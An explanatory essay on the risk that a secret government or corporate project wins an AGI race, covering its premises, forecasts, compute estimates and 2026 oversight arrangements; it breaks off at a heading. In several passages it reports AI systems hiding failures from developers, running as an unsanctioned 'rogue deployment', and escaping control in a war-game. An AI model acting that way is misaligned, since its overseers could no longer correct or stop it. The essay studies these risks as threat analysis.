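# Secret AGI projects and the risk that the winner of an AI race causes an existential catastrophe

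## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build one, and officials in Washington and Beijing are anxious about the advantage it could give the country that has it first. Some people who study the risks of AI worry that a secret project could reach AGI before anyone else and cause a disaster that humanity cannot undo, because its staff skimped on precautions to win and nobody outside was in a position to warn them. The project might belong to a defence or intelligence agency, a government frightened of its rivals, or a private company.

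These writers are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. An unending tyranny would count, even if everyone survived it. One route to catastrophe is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment does not guarantee a good outcome, since an aligned AGI in the hands of a would-be dictator does what the dictator wants.

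Definitions of AGI vary. The 2025 AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which explains the worry about secrecy at length, defines AGI as a system that matches the best human at every cognitive task. A superintelligence is a more capable AI system, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip three times as fast as an H100 would count as three.

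### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI gives its first holder great power.
2. A well-funded secret project could be the first to build it.
3. Competition makes that project take fewer precautions.
4. Secrecy removes the outsiders who would catch its mistakes.
5. The resulting failure could be irreversible.

The conclusion is that a secret project could win the race to AGI and cause an existential catastrophe partly because of the racing and the secrecy.

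The power in premise 1 is partly military. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials believe AGI would greatly speed up surveillance, weapons research and hacking, and that the first country to have it might be able to take a rival's nuclear arsenal offline. At the extreme, whoever has AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to overrule every rival.

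Premise 3 assumes a race in which each developer gains by finishing first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models such a race, in which each team has reason to finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be".

The case for premise 4 rests on how few people would be involved. The AI Futures Project expects that, in a secret project, a few dozen staff would be responsible for determining whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore.

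As for premise 5, engineers can recover from most failures. When SpaceX's test rockets blow up, the engineers find the fault in their simulations and try again. The same essay distinguishes AI failures that developers can find and fix in this way from failures that the AI system tries to hide from them. Once AI systems are more capable than their developers and have wide access to the world, a single hidden failure could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

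### What is left if a premise fails

The argument requires all five premises to be true, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if the argument as a whole fails, much of it can still be true.

If AGI does not bring great power, a secret project can still have a bad accident, but other governments and companies remain strong enough to contain it. The race might go on anyway, because developers who wrongly believe that AGI will make them all-powerful have the same reason to hurry as those who are right.

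Even if no secret project could come first, the known developers would still be racing, and could still fail irreversibly. Time describes a role-playing exercise in Paris based on this version of the argument, with a plot that doesn't depend on a secret project. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played teams competing for AGI, and put their resources into making AI more capable while neglecting safety. One team eventually released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and in the story the model escaped human control and killed everyone. The designers had written the danger into the rules, so the ending isn't evidence that a real race would go that way.

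Without competitive pressure, a secret project has time to be careful, but it can still make an honest mistake that nobody outside sees. The AI Futures Project points out that even if the AGI were perfectly aligned, the few people in charge could use it to take over the US government and later the world. Their rule might become impossible to undo, which writers on the subject call lock-in.

Premise 4 is false if outsiders would not have caught the mistake anyway, or if reviewers inside the project are just as good. A secret project is then no more dangerous than an equally rushed open one. It could even be safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when no team knows anything about any team's capabilities, including its own. Premise 5 is false if people could reverse the failure. The argument is then a warning about a serious, perhaps terrible, accident from which the survivors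 would learn.

Some people think the danger doesn't depend on all five premises. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody today knows how to control a superintelligence, and that an AI doesn't take on the preferences of whoever is closest to it. It therefore makes no difference who wins or how careful they mean to be. On that view, a slow, public, well-meaning project would also end in extinction, and nobody would be safer if premises 2, 3 and 4 were all false. Someone would still need the five premises to blame secrecy and racing for the catastrophe, and to expect that less of either would help.

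### Who would build it

A defence or intelligence agency would want AGI for fighting and spying. Its money comes from the state budget, and legislators may approve it without knowing what it buys, though they would have to approve a lot. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which Time compares to paying for a dozen Manhattan Projects every year. But only the agency's own chiefs, the head of government and the legislators with permission to know could stop such an agency.

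The political leaders of a frightened government would mainly want to keep a rival from building AGI first. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that no American should accept a world in which China could outcompete the United States in AI. Such a government can spend tax revenue and take over what others have already built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once respected scientists thought superintelligence was close, intelligence agencies would probably start watching the relevant researchers, and the state could have a promising project "promptly nationalized". Courts, legislators and voters can restrain a democratic government, but there may be nobody inside a dictatorship who can restrain it.

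A company wants profit, and its leaders may also believe the world will be safer if they build AGI before somebody worse does. Its investors and customers expect to see products in return for their money, which makes it hard for the company to work in secret. It also has the longest list of people who could stop it, including its board, investors, regulators, judges and employees who talk to the press.

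These three can merge. The AI Futures Project describes why a company's leaders would want to tell the president about their secret project. A president who learns of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who has already agreed to protect it from Chinese spies will see the whistleblower as a traitor. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, makes a related objection to Bostrom's picture of agencies discovering a private project and seizing it, calling it politically naive to assume that technology firms are not already bound up with the national security state. A company with that kind of backing would have both private money and official protection, and many of the people who could otherwise stop it would no longer be much of an obstacle.

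### Hiding a project and hiding its progress

A secret project here means one whose backers hide its existence or its real progress from the public and most of the government. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of a project whose existence was hidden. Its leaders worked hard to keep it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding.

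Hiding progress is much easier, and AI companies already do it routinely. The AI Futures Project guesses that the public usually hears of a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. Meanwhile, the company can use the system for its own work, a practice known as internal deployment.

A developer can have an ordinary motive for secrecy, such as not wanting to help its competitors in the race. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy was mild, since METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what it had to leave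 out.

Each kind of hiding makes a different premise harder to defend. A well-known company that conceals only its latest results can buy chips and hire scientists openly, so it is easy to see how it could be first. But Premise 4 is harder to defend for such a company, because some outsiders do get access to its unreleased models. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A project that nobody knows about has no outside evaluators, but it must get compute, electricity and staff without anyone noticing, so it is harder to see how it could be first.

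### Where the argument came from

Premise 1 began with the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He also made two claims that are usually left out. The first is that human survival depends on building the machine early. The second, which shows he had seen the problem of control, is that the good outcome requires the machine to be "docile enough". Gizmodo includes both claims, but the quotation in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, leaves them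 out.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author, added competition to the argument in 1993. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government feared it, because the advantages were so great that banning the technology would only let someone else have it first.

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect". If intelligence can jump sharply, what happens to everyone depends mostly on the makeup of the first mind to cross a threshold such as self-improvement, and its builders must get it right on the first try. The first mover in this argument is the machine, and it hardly matters who employs the builders. The economist Robin Hanson thought the effect was exaggerated. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he recalls debating with Yudkowsky whether first movers would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and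 industry had. The audience at the debate ended almost evenly split.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* added competing organisations to the argument. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises its account of a "race dynamic" in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. In the same notes, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objects that customers may reward careful firms, and that an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful, in which case precautions need not slow a developer down. Bostrom also wrote that AI research, unlike some other routes to superintelligence, needed only a personal computer and so would be hard to monitor. That claim has dated, because today's data centres are easier to detect.

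Premise 4 came last, and it reverses an earlier opinion. Bostrom had thought it might be worth isolating an international AI project almost completely from the world. The AI Futures Project essay describes a similar earlier view, that openness was dangerous because it would speed up the race. Its author dropped that view after deciding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway.

Since then, AI has begun to do part of the work of improving AI. Forethought, a research group, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions following one another quickly. By late 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and had tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is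 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR concluded from its work at the four companies that AI agents in internal use could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

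The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this depends heavily on the acceleration compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation and allows that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could appear, though METR saw none.

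Automating research also makes a project easier to keep secret, because fewer people know about it and could talk. News got out about both Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and Maven, its image-analysis work for the Pentagon. Research that AI systems carry out needs fewer people than either project did.

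## Who could run a secret AGI project, and is there evidence of one?

There is no public evidence that any government is secretly building AGI. Most of the debate about whether one will concerns the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

### The forecast of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought the government's relationship with the AI companies would probably resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and that the state would not have to own them. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture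 with the government.

His main reason was espionage. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and he thought no private company could keep those files from China's intelligence services without the government's help. He also thought it reckless to give a chief executive sole command of something as powerful as a superintelligence, when democracies insist on civilian control of their armies. And he expected that somebody would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run by three months while a rival caught up. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he wasn't confident that a government project would make them well.

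Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and then very fast, as Congress did in the spring of 2020, when it went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The atomic bomb project started more slowly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. The lack of a visible project in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, which still has two years to come true.

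A better objection is that governments rarely take over an industry just because their armies depend on it. The US military depends on electricity, steel and computing, and the government buys all three from private suppliers. It keeps only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a bomber built with the steel. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls almost the whole chain of production. If AGI turns out to be a general-purpose input that needs secret data and tools before it is useful to military and intelligence agencies, they can let companies build it in public and hide what they do with it.

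AGI differs from electricity in how easily a thief could use it. Someone who steals an AGI needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals the plans for a power station still has to build one. That gives a government good reason to guard the model itself, but it could do so by posting guards and vetting staff, without running the project. It might also act too late, when several companies already have the technology and seizing one of them would achieve little.

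### From forecast to official proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation, in the annual report chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the project's supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority for US defence orders, so that suppliers would have to serve the project first.

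This was a proposal for a public programme that would pay existing companies. The commission also found that the United States was ahead of China in AI models, advanced chips and total compute. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

No government AGI project had been announced by early December 2026. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is public, and the Department of Energy runs it to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI.

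### How likely is a government-led project?

The most careful attempt to quantify this is *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts included people who had worked at the Department of Defense, the CIA and a national laboratory. Participants first made estimates privately. They then saw one another's estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, with no pressure to agree.

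The organisers asked about a system that makes AI research ten times faster, avoiding the term AGI. Participants were asked to assume that someone in the United States builds the first such system by the end of 2035, and to give the probability that the project is government-led. A project counted as government-led if the government both decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished system to use as it likes.

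The average answer was 34%, with policy experts at 40% and forecasters at 28%. Participants also divided the total among five ways the government could do it.

| Route | What the government does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinates several laboratories in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | Hires one willing company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | Builds the system itself from start to finish | 4% |
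| Nationalisation | Takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | Forces one company to build the system | 3% |

If the project is government-led, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project builds AGI first.

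Workshop participants were not asked whether the project would be secret. They gave government laboratories of any kind only a 4% chance, and that includes the classic picture of a secret project, a hidden government laboratory that does everything itself. The more likely routes involve companies whose staff and data centres are already well known. That makes secrecy harder but not impossible, since the Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors.

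These estimates are uncertain. The average participant's 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Among the 35 past American innovations in the historical data, the government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of the advances in AI. A statistical tool that weighted each group of cases equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, well above what the participants believed. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 13% on a similar question.

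Workshop participants who expected a government project mostly pointed to the military threat from China and the government's record with ambitious technologies. Doubters mentioned tight budgets, a political preference for private enterprise and the government's lack of in-house experts. They also thought AI might move too fast for the government. A company might build a system that speeds up research tenfold before AI had done anything dramatic enough to alarm Washington.

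### What Manhattan Project money would buy

The US government could afford such a project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what it could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, a share worth about $122 billion a year when they wrote. NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion.

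Suppose the government spent at the Apollo rate for three years and put four-fifths of the money into hardware, while chips gave 30% more computation per dollar each year. Running those chips for 100 days at realistic efficiency would yield about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which developers use to measure the size of training runs. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the government's run would be more than 5,000 times as large.

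Berg and Ho got a similar answer from chip sales. If the trend in Nvidia's revenue continued and the government pooled the AI chips in the country, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Overall, they estimated that a national project could do a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, about two years ahead of schedule. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this by giving the project priority over other customers.

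Their figures depend on everything going well. Developers usually need a series of smaller trial runs before a very large one, and these take time however much money is available. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

Private companies now spend this much without a national project. In February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. AI accounted for much of both. Each budget is well above the $122 billion equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak, and together they are more than one and a half times the Apollo figure. Time's comparison with a dozen Manhattan Projects a year is more striking because it uses the bomb project's total cost in today's dollars, not its share of what was then a much smaller economy.

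A state can no longer get ahead just by outspending everyone else. Much of the speed-up in Berg and Ho's calculation comes from putting existing chips under one organisation, which they estimate would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. But a government can pool the country's chips only by taking them from companies, which would notice. A government that wanted to keep its project secret would have to build up a second stock of chips, in competition with the richest companies in the world.

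### The precedent of secret cryptography

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of academic researchers before. The best examples come from cryptography, the mathematics of codes. Until the 1970s, two people exchanging coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key that is needed to decode it. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method in 1974.

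Working independently of GCHQ, the academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman arrived at Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its own discovery secret until 1997. It had the practical method about four years before the academics but did little with it, whereas the academic version later protected online shopping and banking.

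IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and makes codes for the US government, kept another important secret for longer, some 16 years. It was differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes in which the attacker encodes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the coded versions differ. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990 and found that the Data Encryption Standard, a code IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the code to withstand it. The NSA knew about it too, and after talks with the agency IBM agreed to say nothing.

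Secret researchers can read everything public researchers publish without sharing their own work. If this advantage were all that mattered, an agency with good researchers should always be at least as advanced as the open literature, in AI as in cryptography.

But Cocks needed no equipment. He is said to have worked out his method in a single evening at home, where security rules prevented him from writing it down. AI researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and the most important tests take enormous numbers of chips. The NSA also employed many of the best mathematicians in its field for decades, when few people elsewhere studied codes. AI researchers have far more places to work, most of which pay better than the government. The leading AI companies no longer publish their best methods, so an agency that relied on published research would fall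 behind them.

A secret idea could still matter a great deal if it sharply reduced the compute needed for training. An agency that could get the same results with a hundredth of the compute would not need a huge stock of chips, and the history of cryptography would be a better guide. Nobody can rule this out, but a small group would have to find something that several rich companies had missed, even though those companies were looking for it and could test far more ideas.

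### Signs that a hidden project would leave

A state project would need researchers and chips to match the leading companies, and outsiders know a fair amount about both. The people who built today's leading models work for companies. A government could hire some of them, but their colleagues would very likely notice if a few hundred left.

The NSA is the most plausible American agency to run a secret AGI project. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and some of its best tools are highly classified. However, testing models takes far fewer people and chips than building them, so the NSA's ability to understand an AGI wouldn't show that it could build one.

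Berg and Ho estimated that all the AI training hardware in the United States in mid-2025 was worth about $99 billion, which is less than one year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. A purchase of that size would leave a large gap in the records of analysts who trace chips to their owners.

A smaller stock is easier to explain, because some government computing is legitimately classified. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for US government customers, including those who handle secret and top-secret material. It planned to add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, less than a fifth of what Berg and Ho's national project would draw. The public will not know what runs in these data centres, even though Amazon has announced them. They would be big enough for a serious research programme, but the leading companies would still have much more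 computing power.

China is harder to assess. The commission described numerous Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government and others "ostensibly private". China has run secret technical programmes before, including Project 596, which produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. Its leaders can direct companies and laboratories without public debate. But the commission also found that China was short of advanced chips, and a secret project would have to compete for them with the country's public projects.

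### States and companies in late 2026

The Trump administration has drawn closer to the AI companies without taking them over. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves most of the enforcement to the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but said it was only "a start".

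Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the companies keep these promises, more outsiders will see their unreleased work, and it will become harder to hide a project inside a company.

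The intelligence agencies' role is less visible. Days after the accord, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei reports that the NSA, one of the agencies Clayton oversees, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei likens this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

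The best-documented secret of 2026 again concerned cryptography, but this time the companies had made the discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Constantin notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the companies will not publish their methods.

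According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been talking since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei reports that this alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. The companies' own statement confirms the discoveries and the consultation, but the request to pause remains uncertain.

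For several months, a few companies and a small part of the government knew about an important new ability of AI systems, but the public did not. The secret concerned only one ability and ended with a public warning, but it shows how a company's secret can become a state secret without nationalisation.

Outsiders cannot tell from the NSA's alarm at what the companies found whether the agency has an advanced AI project of its own. It may have been alarmed because it has no such project. But an agency that already knew about the weaknesses and was using them would also want the companies to stop looking. The NSA once preferred that IBM keep quiet about an attack the agency already knew.

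None of this is a government-led project by the workshop's definition. Its organisers decided that a company's training run would not count just because the White House received daily reports on it and could halt it. The government would also have to acquire the finished system. The NSA's reported role is roughly similar. It lets officials learn early what the companies have built and gives them some power to hold it back, but the companies still own the models and decide what to train next.

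### Where public evidence ends

The public does not know which models the administration held back, why it keeps the practice quiet, or what classified contracts allow agencies to do with the models they get. An agency could take a company's finished model and train it further on secret data, using far fewer chips than the company needed to build it. Such a project would leave almost none of the signs of building a model from scratch, and the company's staff might not know how capable the result was.

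## Could a secret project get ahead and stay ahead?

A secret project would have two advantages over more open rivals. It can read what they publish while publishing nothing itself. And if it has better AI than they do, it can use that AI to speed up its research and build even better AI.

Reading others' published work without publishing its own helps a project most when it is already ahead. Its rivals can't copy methods they have never seen, and may not know that those methods work. A project that is behind gains less, since the companies announce their results late and leave out their best methods. To get ahead, a project needs an advantage of its own, and the one people discuss most is AI that does research.

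### How a six-month lead could grow

Suppose a project starts six months ahead, meaning that its rivals would need six months to reach its present abilities. Its AI then makes its research *m* times as fast as theirs. In *t* months the project makes as much progress as the rivals would make in *mt* months, while the rivals make *t* months' worth. The lead is therefore

6 + (*m* − 1)*t* months.

If *m* = 5 and *t* = 6, six months of faster research extends the lead from 6 months to 6 + 4 × 6 = 30 months.

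This depends on the rivals staying slow. If they get the same fivefold speed-up on the first day, the lead stops growing, and the six months of work that separates them from the project takes them 1.2 months.

A more realistic case is that the rivals also get the speed-up, but later. If it comes simply from having AI of a certain quality, they will get it six months later, when their own AI is as good as the project's was at the start. By then they are behind by 30 months of progress at their old speed, which they can cover in six months at their new speed. The project's lead is therefore still six months, but the gap in abilities is much wider, so those six months could be worth a lot more to the project than before.

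Diminishing returns also shrink the lead. Suppose each month's worth of progress takes the project 10% more work than the one before, while the rivals keep their old pace because they are still solving the easier problems. In six months the project does 30 months' worth of work but makes only about 14.5 months' worth of progress.

| What happens | Lead after six months |
|---|---|
| The project is five times as fast and its rivals stay slow | 30 months |
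| The same, but with diminishing returns of 10% a month | 14.5 months |
| The rivals get the same speed-up at the end of the six months | 6 months |
| The rivals get the same speed-up at the start | 1.2 months |

The project might also do better than the formula suggests, because *m* could rise as its AI improves. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI automates AI research, though experts disagree a good deal. But rivals with similar chips who follow the same path would still reach the same point about six months later. The lead would last longer only if the project used those six months to hold its rivals back or had an advantage they would never get.

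### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

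The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years' worth of its earlier progress each year. METR thought the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

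The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, which would produce a similar rise in scores. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

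This was not a controlled experiment, and nobody can observe how the same research at Anthropic would have gone without AI. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

A company's rivals could easily misjudge how fast it is moving. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Well-informed people had also expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Even Anthropic may have been slow to recognise what was happening. METR's *Review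 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

However, METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas *m* compares a project with its rivals. If the rivals had gained nothing from AI, *m* would be 1.9, and a six-month lead would grow to 11.4 months after half a year. If AI had made the rivals 1.5 times as fast, *m* would be about 1.27, and the lead would grow to only 7.6 months.

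### Why a fivefold advantage is hard to get

Cotra explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. An AI system's abilities depend on how much compute its developers use to train it and how efficient their methods are. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

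Finding better methods takes both labour and compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work to find methods two to three times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so by late 2026 they may need to do about ten times as much, which Cotra compares to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

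By the same square-root rule, a project with the same chips as its rivals would need 25 times their labour to do research five times as fast. A secret project could have that much more labour only if its AI were much better than its rivals' AI, or if its rivals hardly used AI.

The limit is lower still if some kinds of work cannot substitute for others. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding can raise output only by a limited amount when other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers previously spent half their time on other work, even instant, free code would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI may also come to do much of the remaining work.

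### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to measure directly how much research its AI agents can do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly coding agents are speeding up the company's work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

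Researchers also changed what they asked the agents to do during those months, so the figures may reflect better agents, users who had learned which tasks to give them, or both. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

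OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

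*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tasks much tidier than real research. Forecasters often estimate the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly 27 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about nine. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

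Naam's critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, and that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible. Naam has little data on Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. Agents limited to short tasks could still speed up research a lot, since a researcher can assign dozens of tasks a day and correct the failures. But that limit makes it unlikely that a project could soon run its research with almost no people, which is when secrecy would be easiest and *m* might be largest.

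The doubling at Anthropic is probably real, and AI probably explains much of it. But several companies are speeding up at about the same time, and no published evidence shows one of them doing research five times as fast as the next fastest.

### A hidden project with far fewer chips

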